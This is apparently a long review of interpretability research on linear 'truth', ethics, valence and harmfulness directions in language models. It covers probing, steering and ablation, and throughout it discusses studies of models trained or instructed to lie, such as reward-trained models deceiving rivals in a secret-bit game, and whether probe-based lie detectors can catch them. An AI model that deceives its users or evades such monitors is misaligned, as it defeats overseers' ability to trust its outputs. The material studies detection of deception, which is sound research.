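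Bürger and colleagues remedy this by fitting on both affirmative and negated statements, so that the t_P term averages out. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes their classifier, which uses least squares to find a direction that predicts truth and logistic regression to find one that predicts polarity. It then projects each activation onto both directions and classifies the pair of projections. Bürger's online summary of *Truth is Universal* reports 95% accuracy at detecting a model's lies in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

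A reader asked whether t_G might be a combination of narrower features, and Bürger replied that the team could not rule this out. Balancing affirmative and negated statements rules out polarity as an alternative explanation to truth, but it doesn't rule out others. For example, the Marks/Bürger probes also used negated statements but failed the compliance test by von Klinski and colleagues.

### From the early layers to the middle

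Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer per model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* fitted a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using the activation at each statement's final full stop. Probes fitted on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on held-out affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 at layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

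The researchers also measured how much of the truth-related variance each of Bürger's directions explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.10. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, which was declining. The researchers conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth. One plausible reading is that the model retrieves where Paris is before it combines that fact with "not", but the researchers did not intervene on the activations to test this.

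In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute probes' failure to generalise to negated statements more to the model than to the probe. They fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics, tested them on the negated versions, and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

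But they also used only one layer per model, the one where the variance between true and false statements was largest relative to the variance within each group. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12 or 13, close to where the Boston researchers found t_G and t_P about equally strong. A probe there should be near the boundary between success and failure, so the mixed result may be due as much to the layer as to the model.

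The reversal also does not always end by the middle layers. Levinstein and Herrmann found a reversal near the end of the network, in an older model and with nonlinear classifiers fitted on several topics at once. The layer numbers for Llama 3.1 8B are therefore not a guide to where a probe becomes safe to use in another model.

### Statements the model has to work out

Some statements require more than recalling a fact, and their truth becomes readable in later layers. The Boston researchers used equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" and counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes for statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 onward. At layer 12, a probe fitted and tested on one-step equations still had an AUROC of only about 0.65, and the equations' truth became readable much later in the network.

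Statements with lists of five cities never became fully readable, even to a probe fitted on them, which reached only about 0.82 at layer 25. A probe fitted on lists of two cities was almost perfect on those lists but scored 0.57 on lists of five. With two cities, the model can check that both are in the country instead of counting, and performance dropped as soon as the lists had three.

These results are evidence against a single direction for "correctness" that covers both recall and calculation. They do not show what the model failed to do, because the researchers did not measure whether it could answer the harder questions itself, and the harder statements were also longer. A model that only reads an equation may not check it by the full stop, so a low score at that token is weak evidence about what the model could calculate if asked.

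### Knowledge against output

The middle layers also matter when a model gives false answers, because a probe there may track what the model represents as true instead of what it outputs. Mallen and colleagues provide the main early evidence for this. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob.

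Bob's errors follow rules that produce plausible mistakes. For example, when asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, a model in Bob's context outputs "yes" if the city's longitude is positive, which tests for east instead of north. Bob is therefore right about many cities, and the answers under the two names differ on only some questions.

To measure how well probes fitted on Alice's prompts transferred to Bob's, Mallen and colleagues calculated

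recovery = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Every AUROC here measures how well a probe predicts the true answer. The ceiling comes from a probe fitted and tested in Alice's contexts, and the floor from one fitted to Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. Across the tasks, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.89. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85.

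That figure comes from logistic regression on contrast pairs. Mallen and colleagues advise caution about it because it uses activations at the answer token, which their fine-tuning had not covered. Logistic regression at the last token of the prompt, before any answer, recovered 81%, so the result does not depend on including a candidate answer in the input.

Recovery was just as high on tasks that put the name first as on the arithmetic tasks, where the name comes after the sum. The best method recovered 91% on the hemisphere questions and 98% on questions about whether one sentence implies another, both of which put the name first. The order could have mattered because a language model processes each token using only the text before it. When the name comes after the sum, the activations at the sum are identical for Alice and Bob, and the final token can draw on them in either case, which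 could have made the test too easy.

The choice of layer also did not bias the test. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which the probe's margin over chance, on Alice's validation data, was at least 95% of its maximum over all layers. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.95, they would choose the first layer to reach 0.9275. They used no data from Bob to make this choice, so they could not have picked a layer because the probe happened to follow the truth there.

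The same rule could fail badly on negated statements. In the Boston researchers' data, probes for affirmative statements were already almost perfect at layer 4, so the rule would choose a layer in or near the range where those probes give reversed results on negated statements. A probe at an early layer may avoid picking up the model's output but instead pick up a property that the model has not yet combined with the rest of the sentence.

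Mallen and colleagues' result shows that these probes do not measure only the answer the model outputs. It does not show whether they measure the truth or Alice's answer, because Alice is right by design on every question. The researchers also warn that fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the models' natural circuitry, and that Alice's and Bob's knowledge did not have to compete with that of many other characters. They consider it implausible that, in most contexts, an ordinary base model represents what Jennifer Aniston knows.

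Later work gives mixed support for relying on the middle layers. Choosing an earlier layer avoided the reversals in the secret-bit game but not those in long conversations. *Did you lie?* tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models that its researchers had trained to lie. The models' written reasoning gave evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every detector based on activations or answer probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Mallen and colleagues had also trained their models to give false answers, so training alone does not explain the difference.

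### What the state before an answer must contain

In the last layer, the activation at the final token of a prompt has a special job. The model computes its next word from that activation alone. To do so, it gives each word k in its vocabulary a score u_k·x̂, where x̂ is the rescaled activation and u_k is a fixed vector for that word. The difference between the scores for "True" and "False" is

(u_True − u_False)·x̂

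The model gives "True" a higher probability than "False" exactly when the dot product of its final normalized activation with u_True − u_False is positive, where u_True and u_False are the unembedding vectors for the two words. That direction is therefore a perfect linear probe for which word the model favours, whether the output depends on the facts, an instruction or an assigned character. High accuracy at predicting the answer from this position follows from the network's architecture.

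The model's answer is therefore always a strong signal at the last layer, and a truth probe there can follow it instead of truth. Not every probe will, because the activation can also contain other information. Mallen and colleagues found that their probes sometimes followed the model's output in later layers. The choice of word cannot be the only cause of such reversals, because probes in the secret-bit game reversed even though the letter codes were random.

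The Boston researchers' experiments with instructions show how much token position matters. They put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then took the activation at the final colon. For simple facts, the directions fitted to these activations were almost perpendicular to those fitted on bare statements. At layer 25, a probe fitted on two-step equations transferred weakly to simple facts without the added text, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

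Changing the colon to a full stop made little difference, but dropping the word "Answer" left the directions close to those from bare statements, even though the question remained. Prompts that began with nonsense ("Green table running bright.") and ended in "Answer:" also changed the directions, though less than the question did. The largest change seems to need both a question about correctness and a token position where the answer comes next.

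The probes may transfer better because the question leads the models to represent truth in a common form. They may also be detecting a coming "yes" or "no", a signal that would be similar for equations and cities. Truth and the expected answer agree in all these prompts, and the researchers did not analyse the models' subsequent outputs.

### Probes that predict the instructed answer

An instruction to answer falsely would separate a statement's truth from the model's answer. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, the researchers used such an instruction alongside truthful and neutral ones. They took the activation just before the model replied "True" or "False" and labelled each statement with the answer the instruction called for.

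Their probes predicted this label well above chance under all three instructions. In Llama, under the deceptive instruction, the average accuracy of a probe based on Bürger's general direction rose from about 50% in the first eight layers to about 80% at layer 15. The researchers write that "a single mid-layer hyper-plane" predicts the instructed label under all three prompts. They infer that the model preserves the factual signal and that later layers then change which word it outputs.

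That inference does not follow, because they fitted a separate probe for each layer and each instruction. Under the deceptive instruction, the label is always the opposite of the truth. A probe fitted under that instruction can therefore succeed by using either a truth direction with its sign reversed or a direction for the coming answer with its sign unchanged. The table shows what each account predicts for a model that obeys perfectly.

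| What the direction represents | Accuracy of separately fitted probes | Truthful and deceptive directions | Accuracy of the truthful probe, frozen, on deceptive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the statement | High under both instructions | Opposite | Close to 0% |
| Coming answer | High under both instructions | The same | High |

All accuracies in the table are for the instructed answer. The paper reports results only for the column that does not distinguish the two accounts. A hyperplane that actually predicted the instructed label under all three prompts would be evidence against the paper's conclusion, because its classification of each fact would reverse whenever the instruction did.

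The models' behaviour is better evidence that they distinguish true statements from false ones. Under the deceptive instruction, Llama answered correctly on only 10% of plain affirmative statements, and it could not be wrong so consistently without making that distinction somewhere. But this doesn't show whether a separate representation of truth remains in the activation just before the reply, after the model has used it to choose the opposite word.

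The models also departed from their instructions often enough to provide cases where the instructed answer differs from the one they gave. Gemma, told to answer incorrectly, still gave the correct answer on 44% of negated statements. Comparing the probe's scores with both answers in these cases could show which one the scores track, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

They also measured how far the average activation moves between instructions, using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once. In Llama, the deceptive instruction caused a large shift around layers 10 to 16, while the truthful and neutral instructions gave similar averages. But each average covers both true and false statements, so most of the difference between them cancels out. The shift shows that the activations reflect the change of instruction,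 and it would appear even if the direction for truth had not moved.

### Reading after the reply

Taking the activation after the answer avoids the problem that the next word is the answer, but the reading can then depend on how far back the relevant claim lies. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that end in a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. The final activation can draw on everything before it, but it may not contain a judgement of one earlier sentence in the same form as it did right after that sentence.

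Adding the same phrase to the end of every conversation improved transfer significantly. This gives all the examples the same last token, but it may also change what the model computes at that token, as "Answer:" did in the Boston experiments.

Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to Mistral 7B on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. When they varied the wording of the prompts, average recovery across their methods was 41%. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised it to 61%, mainly because of gains in the methods that do not use labels to find the direction. For logistic regression at the last token of the prompt, however, the added question lowered recovery from 70% to 57%.

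## What steering and ablation show about a label

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change its activations and observe what it does. Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to an activation h:

h′ = h + cv

Here c sets the size and sign of the push. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along v. If v has length 1, then

h′ = h − (v·h)v

For h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering with c = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). After ablation, every input has the same projection onto v, so later layers cannot use that projection to distinguish inputs.

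People often argue that a "truth direction" must represent truth because steering a model along it makes the model's answers more truthful.

### The early results

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) fitted a truth probe to each of LLaMA-7B's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They then shifted the output of the heads with the most accurate probes towards "true" at every token the model wrote. In Alpaca, a version of the model trained to follow instructions, this raised the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%.

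The score depended on which direction was used for steering. The original LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering and 31.2% with random directions. Directions from logistic regression raised the score to 34.8%, and difference-of-means directions raised it to 42.3%. Strong steering made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, which counts as truthful but not as informative. Li and colleagues made no claim about what the intervention does to the model's internal representations.

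Marks and Tegmark steered a model's judgement of statements it had read. Their prompt showed two Spanish translations with correct labels, then a third for the model to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They pushed the activations at the end of a false statement far enough for the probe to score the average false statement like the average true one. Writing D for the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), they measured

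effect = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

If D is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises it to 0.4 for the false ones, the effect is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. They also steered true statements towards "false" and measured that effect in the same way. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Fitting data | Method | False made true | True made false |
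|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The directions fitted on cities changed judgements about translations, so their effect extended beyond one topic. Difference-of-means directions had much larger effects than logistic-regression directions, although the two classified the translations about equally well. The comparison in the opening section suggests one reason. Scaled by the same rule, the difference-of-means push there is (2, 0) and the logistic-regression push is about (1.22, −0.98), so the latter moves the truth coordinate only 61% as far and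 also changes the other coordinate.

The fifth row is a problem for the common argument. Marks and Tegmark fitted the direction in that row on text that made no factual claims, where the last word was either the most probable continuation or the hundredth most probable. The direction classified truth badly on several datasets, yet it made the model call false translations true almost as effectively as the direction fitted on cities. They suggest this may be because true translations also tend to be probable text, but they list the result among their unanswered questions.

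### Why more truthful answers are not enough

On TruthfulQA, the true answer is also the one the prompt calls for, so steering could make the model's answers more truthful by strengthening its tendency to give whatever answer the prompt calls for. Steering on ordinary questions has the same ambiguity as fitting a probe on them, and the remedy is again to test cases where the true answer and the called-for answer differ.

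The expected effect of steering depends on what the direction represents. A direction might control how the model answers, such as a tendency to be truthful, or it might represent a value, such as "the secret bit is 1". If later layers reverse the bit for rivals, steering the value towards 1 should make the model tell an ally "1" and a rival "0". Steering the answer itself towards 1 should make the model tell both of them "1".

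| What the push increases | When the prompt calls for true answers | When it calls for false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to give the true answer | More true answers | More true answers |
| Tendency to give the prescribed answer | More true answers | More false answers |
| Representation of the bit as 1 | More "1" | More "0" |
| Readiness to answer 1 | More "1" | More "1" |

The third row assumes that the push comes before the layers that combine the bit with the user's role. Only the last column separates the readings, and both early studies belong in the middle column. Swapping the labels on the two example translations could move Marks and Tegmark's experiment to the last column. Pushing a statement towards "true" should then make the model more likely to answer "FALSE" if the direction represents truth, and "TRUE" if it represents the answer the model is about to give.

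### Steering in the secret-bit game

Jayabahu steered models on rival trials along the ally-fitted direction, which ranked those trials backwards in the later layers, and along the mixed-fitted direction, which recovered the true bit perfectly. In the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, which lied to every rival, steering along the mixed-fitted direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the steering vector was 1.35 times as long as the median activation.

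Steering had more effect on a Gemma-2-9B model under instruction. Without steering, the model told rivals the truth on 41.9% of trials where the bit was 1 and on none where it was 0. The mixed-fitted direction read out the truth better than the ally-fitted one but had less effect on behaviour. At layer 32, steering along the mixed-fitted direction varied the 41.9% rate from 36.5% to 52.4%, while steering along the ally-fitted direction varied it from 16.1% to 92.9%.

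The reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B showed the same ordering. Steering along the ally-fitted direction at about 1.1 times the median activation made every answer truthful when the bit was 1. Steering along the mixed-fitted direction had no effect at that strength and made 56.9% of answers truthful at twice the strength.

At layers 8 and 16 of the instructed Gemma model, the two directions were almost identical and had similar effects. At layers 24 and 32 they diverged, and the ally-fitted direction had the stronger effect. They were furthest apart at layer 40, where neither had much effect.

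At layer 24, a strong enough push along either direction made the model give the same answer on every trial, "1" for a positive push and "0" for a negative one, so its answers were all truthful for one value of the bit and all false for the other. Qwen2.5-14B showed a milder version of this effect when it had to work out the bit. As the push went from negative to positive, truthful answers rose from 52.6% to 68.9% when the bit was 1 and fell from 18.6% to 11.4% when it was 0.

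Jayabahu points out that a constant push cannot show whether the model is using the truth or is only biased towards one answer. If the model uses the direction to represent the bit, a push towards 1 makes every bit look like 1. If the direction only favours the answer 1, the push makes answers true and false on the same trials as in the first case.

The sign of the effect is weak evidence for the last row of the table. In the instructed Gemma model, steering towards 1 made the model tell rivals "1" more often, as that row predicts. The third row predicts "0" more often, but only if the model reverses the bit for rivals after the steered layer, which nobody has established. Jayabahu also steered only rival trials, so there is no comparison with allies.

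### Removing a direction without removing the information

Ablation seems to be a cleaner test because a model that uses the bit should play worse without it, but removing one direction may not remove the bit. When Jayabahu removed the mixed-fitted direction from the reward-trained Gemma model, its answers to allies did not change, and a new probe fitted to the ablated activations still recovered the bit with an AUROC of 1.000. A model that stores truth twice, as (t, t), would behave the same way, because deleting the first coordinate leaves a copy in the second.

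Jayabahu then removed up to eight directions at once. At layer 32, removing two or more lowered the new probe's AUROC to about 0.60, still slightly above 0.58, the top of the range for shuffled labels. At layer 24, the AUROC never fell below 0.91. The model remained truthful to allies on at least 99.8% of trials throughout. Because some information about the bit remained after every ablation, Jayabahu draws no conclusion about whether the model uses it.

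Replacing the whole activation with one from another trial did reverse the model's answers every time. The model therefore relies on something at that position, but the swap changes the bit, the role and the planned answer together, so it can't separate their effects.

### Narrow directions steer better than a general one

Ying and colleagues compared directions that classify one kind of truth with a direction that works across all their datasets. They added each to the output of layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B and tested the model on 1,024 factual questions. For each question q, they paired the correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

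log P(a⁺ | q) − log P(a⁻ | q)

The 14 narrow directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. On the questions where the model was already most confident, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11. Steering had almost no effect on questions where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer.

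The effective directions made the wrong answer less probable without changing the correct answer's probability. They reinforced knowledge the model was already expressing and did not correct its mistakes. Ying and colleagues call the effects modest, and they used a single layer and steering strength.

They offer two explanations for the general direction's failure. It may mix factual truth with sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The general direction may also be a sum of narrower directions that the model uses separately, so it could work well for monitoring but be useless for control. Neither explanation shows what the narrow directions represent, because the correct answer was also the expected one on every question.

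### Opposite effects at different turns

Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B before and after the conversations in which its factuality scores had reversed. They used a new direction, fitted to activations from just before the model's reply, that predicts whether the true answer to a generic question is "Yes". In an empty context, steering along this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "No" more likely. For questions about consciousness, steering had a similar effect before and after the consciousness conversation.

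Steering that works in an empty context, and even in one long conversation, can have the opposite effect in another, which makes it risky as a way to control a model. The reversal's implications for the label are less clear. Lampinen and colleagues attribute it to a change in the model's representations. But a direction that kept its meaning could also produce a reversal if the model were inverting the true answers, as in the third row of the table. Consistent with this explanation, the model answered every chakra question wrongly by the end of the chakras conversation.

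Steering the same direction with the opposite day prompt would help decide between these accounts, because that prompt includes an explicit instruction to invert answers. The published steering results cover only the two conversations.

### Pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can also succeed by making the model compute its answer in a way it ordinarily doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for activation patching, which replaces an activation's projection onto v with its value from another input. To patch from input A into input B, with v of length 1, one computes

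h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Their example is a network that copies a number x from input to output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

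Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third unit, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the patch uses that difference to switch on the second unit. The patch can therefore misleadingly appear to locate where the network stores x.

Steering can mislead even more easily in this network. Adding c to the second unit alone raises the output by 2c, although that unit never varies on real inputs. Patching the second unit alone would have no effect, because its value is zero for both inputs. Steering along a direction can therefore change behaviour even if the model never uses that direction to distinguish one input from another.

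Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and it should name Mary as the recipient. The researchers used optimisation to find a direction inside one feed-forward layer that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for Mary over John by 46.7%. Patching the entire layer increased the preference by 8%, so the layer was not normally passing on this information.

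Makelov and colleagues also removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. If the direction had really carried the signal, this should have made little difference, but the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction from the residual stream largely kept its effect after the same removal, going from 140.7% to 127.5% (above 100% means the preference reversed). Most truth directions come from the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely.

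### Does a direction have to be used to represent something?

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. A set of activations represents a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory, not as strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

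A successful probe establishes the first condition. For the second, Harding asks for an intervention that reduces the information available to every plausible probe, leaves the activation otherwise unchanged, and makes the model perform worse. Jayabahu's ablations failed the first of these requirements, because new probes could still recover the bit. Leaving the rest of the activation unchanged is also difficult, because one activation carries many properties, and removing information about truth may also damage the planned answer.

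The third condition allows for confident mistakes. A genuine representation of truth should mark these as true, and later layers should treat them that way. Marks and Tegmark created such errors artificially by making the model label false translations "TRUE".

The best reason to require that the model use a direction is that representations are supposed to explain behaviour. A model may carry a copy of a number from its prompt through every layer without using it. A probe would read the number perfectly, but the number would not explain anything the model did. Ying and colleagues instead define truth directions by what they encode, whether or not the model uses them, and this can be enough for a monitor.

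Steering and ablation can also miss real representations. The model may store the property in several places, or a backup component may take over when a researcher disturbs the main one. Harding also holds that the pattern of activations represents a property, so if one direction fails to steer the model, that does not show that the model lacks a representation of truth.

Requiring that the model use the direction makes sense when the label is meant to explain the model's answers, but use alone does not show what the direction represents. If the true and prescribed answers always agree on a task, an intervention that removes information about one also removes information about the other, and the model's performance drops whichever one the direction represents. Harding's first two conditions can distinguish them only if the task includes cases where the two answers differ.

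Harding's account also ties each representation to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. It also rejects the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. The dispute over tasks matters for truth directions because their effects can change with the context. On Harding's view, a direction could represent truth when a model labels translations honestly and something else when it plays a spiritual guide. Anyone who calls it a "factuality direction" without specifying a task therefore needs evidence from both.

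## Ethics, valence and harmfulness directions

Researchers have also fitted directions to moral judgements, good and bad outcomes, and harmful requests. Like truth directions, these are subject to aliasing, because a well-trained assistant's usual answer is ethical, socially approved and expected of it at the same time. Their labels are also harder to check, because no reference work settles whether an act is wrong.

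### Rival readings of an ethics direction

Suppose a researcher describes several acts to a model, asks "Is this acceptable?" about each, and fits a direction that separates acceptable acts from wrong ones. The direction could track at least four properties other than acceptability. The conflict cases below are invented.

| Rival | Conflict case | If the direction tracks ethics | If it tracks the rival |
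|---|---|---|---|
| Social approval | In a story, a whole village applauds a man for beating his servant | Low score | High score |
| What the assistant should say | In a debate exercise, the system prompt assigns the model the case for secretly reading a partner's messages | Low score | High score |
| Assent | The question about reading a friend's diary changes to "Is this wrong?" | Low score, as before | High score, because the model now answers "Yes" |
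| Refusal | A billing assistant, told to decline every other topic, receives a request for a soup recipe | High score | Low score |

The opposite-day reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found in their ethics direction is a conflict case of the second kind.

Researchers can construct cases for the last three rivals by changing an instruction or a question, but social approval is harder to separate from ethics. The village story separates ethics from the approval described in the text. However, the people who labelled the fitting data presumably condemn the beating, so the story does not separate ethics from their approval. That would require an act that the labellers accept but that is still wrong, and a researcher who calls such an act wrong takes a side in a moral dispute.

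### One axis for "good" and "true"

In practice, assent is a serious alternative explanation for what these directions measure. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They applied principal component analysis to the activations just before the answer for 134 statements, about half of which the model supported. At layer 28, the first component explained 26.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.892 with the model's decision.

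They then derived one axis from the model's judgements of positive and negative words, and another from its judgements of claims about alphabetical order, such as "'a' comes before 'b'". Scores along the value axis correlated at 0.964 with scores along the word axis and 0.995 with scores along the letter axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model represents "good" and "true" on a shared dimension, which they call the valence-assent axis.

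The axes were much less similar than their scores. The vectors had correlations of 0.556 for words and 0.640 for letters, which correspond to angles of roughly 56 and 50 degrees. When a model is about to answer "right" or "wrong", its activations are likely to form two clusters, and any two directions that separate those clusters well will give highly correlated scores, even if the directions differ.

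Steering along the value axis changed how the model rated the sentiment of news headlines. It also changed which word the model chose from pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no detectable effect on the choice between "apple" and "banana". On factual questions, accuracy rose when steering favoured the right answer and fell when it favoured the wrong one. Steering that made the model more truthful would have raised accuracy on both true and false claims. When steering favoured the wrong answer, the model often produced reasoning to support it. In one case it accepted that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet and explained that "i" comes before "h".

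Without steering, scores on the letter claims predicted the model's own answers better than they predicted the truth in seven of eight models. In Gemma-2-9B the AUROCs were 1.000 for the answer and 0.706 for the truth. The exception was the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, with 0.938 and 0.999. (The paper is inconsistent about whether these figures belong to the value axis or the letter axis.)

A researcher might have called this a truth direction if they had started from the letter claims, or an ethics direction if they had started from the value statements. Neither name would be reliable, because the score is also high when the model simply agrees. This overlap may partly explain why probes fitted on ethical statements worked on factual ones in the study by Ying and colleagues. "Assent" fits most of the results, although it does not obviously explain the choice between two words when the prompt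 makes no claim.

None of these tasks includes cases where goodness and truth conflict. An example would be the true but unwelcome statement "Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year", which should score high on an axis for assent and low on one for valence.

### Testing a valence direction

Valence means how good or bad something is for whoever experiences it. Nobody can check a valence score against what a language model feels, if it feels anything. Li and colleagues, in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, therefore tested the more specific claim that a direction represents whether the outcome the model actually received was good or bad. This matters to anyone who hopes to use such directions as indicators of AI welfare.

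In their text maze, an unavoidable wind carries the model onto a tile that adds or subtracts 15 points. Some runs announce the destination three steps in advance and others do not. In the main comparison, a message then states the change in score in both kinds of run, so the model is told the outcome either way. When the researchers asked whether the score had gone up or down, every model answered correctly every time.

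To test **convergent validity**, they fitted the direction on runs where the message gave a number ("+15") and applied it to runs where the message used words. To test **discriminant validity**, they fitted it on announced runs and applied it to unannounced ones, keeping the numeric message. If the direction represents the outcome, neither change should affect how well it separates good outcomes from bad ones, which the table reports as AUROCs.

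| Model | Unannounced: fitted and read on numbers | Same direction, read on words | Announced: fitted and read | Same direction, read on unannounced runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.670 | 0.648 | 0.830 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.692 | 0.667 | 0.827 | 0.598 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.579 | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.584 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.886 | 0.711 |
| Qwen3-4B after maze training | 0.693 | 0.687 | 0.890 | 0.654 |

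To summarise transfer, Li and colleagues calculated

retained excess = (AUROC after transfer − 0.5) / (AUROC before transfer − 0.5)

For Qwen3-4B, this ratio is 0.87 (0.148/0.170) when the wording changes and 0.24 (0.080/0.330) when the history changes. The paper concludes that the direction depends on how the model came to know the outcome, not on how the message is written.

The second figure slightly overstates the failure, because outcomes are harder to read in unannounced runs with any direction. In Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted on those runs reaches 0.670, which is 0.170 above chance. The announced direction reaches 0.080 above chance, or about 47% of that. Measured this way, the announced direction loses about half its signal in both Qwen models and GPT-oss-20B, but none in Gemma.

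They also edited finished transcripts. In one pair of runs, the good outcome scored 16.51 higher than the bad one just after the wind. Swapping the two announcements changed the difference to −5.09, while swapping the sentences that reported the landing position only reduced it to 14.92. But these transcripts contained no message about points, so only the announcement directly indicated which kind of tile the model would land on. The difference would therefore also reverse if the direction tracked the outcome the model had been told about. The comparison with explicit score messages is better evidence that history matters.

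**Nomological validity** is whether the score behaves as theory predicts. A measure of anticipated value should separate good from bad at the announcement, and the gap should widen as the event approaches. The scores did separate at the announcement, and the gap then widened in three of the four original models, by about 0.15 standard deviations in Qwen3-4B, but shrank in Gemma. Such a measure should also help to predict how many points remain to be won. In Qwen3-4B, the direction accounted for only 3% of the variance that the full set of predictors explained, short of the 10% threshold the researchers had set.

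After reinforcement learning on mazes, that share rose to 38%. The model's behaviour also depended more on the direction. Removing it at three layers reduced the effect of a good or bad announcement on the model's moves by 19%, compared with 2% before training. Yet the retained excess across histories rose only from 0.24 to 0.40, so a direction can become more closely tied to value and still give different readings for the same outcome.

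These results count against the label "valence of the outcome", but they do not rule out every sense of valence. On some psychological theories, an expected gain and a surprising one differ in how good they are. Someone who holds such a theory would have to say in advance which histories should change the score and by how much.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Researchers have had more success in separating the concept of harmfulness from the behaviour of refusal. Chat models refuse most harmful requests, and earlier work had found a direction that governs refusal, which people often took to represent harmfulness as well. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two have different directions.

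They began with harmful requests that a model refused and harmless ones that it answered, where the labels are aliased. The conflict cases were harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. For an activation h, they compared its similarity to the averages of the two ordinary groups:

score(h) = cos(h, μ_harmful, refused) − cos(h, μ_harmless, answered)

Zhao and colleagues calculated this at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat template adds after the instruction. They found that the conflict cases grouped by harmfulness at the first position and by refusal at the second, so the same pair of labels identified different properties at positions a few tokens apart.

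The online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises an objection to the second finding. The model might have answered a harmful request because it misjudged the request as harmless, so the later position could still represent perceived harm. Steering on ordinary requests does not resolve this objection, because steering along either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, even though the cosine similarity between the directions is only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

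To separate perceived harm from refusal, the researchers added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Requests that the model perceives as harmful, which it would normally refuse, now call for an affirmative reply.

| Push applied to a harmless request | Ordinary request | Request with the added question |
|---|---|---|
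| Towards "harmful" | Refuses | Tends to change from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Towards "refusal" | Refuses | Usually stays at "No" |

The first row is also evidence against assent as an explanation, because the same push produces a refusal in one task and "Certainly" in the other. The name "refusal" is less well supported. In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and that the direction may only trigger words the model has learned to use when refusing.

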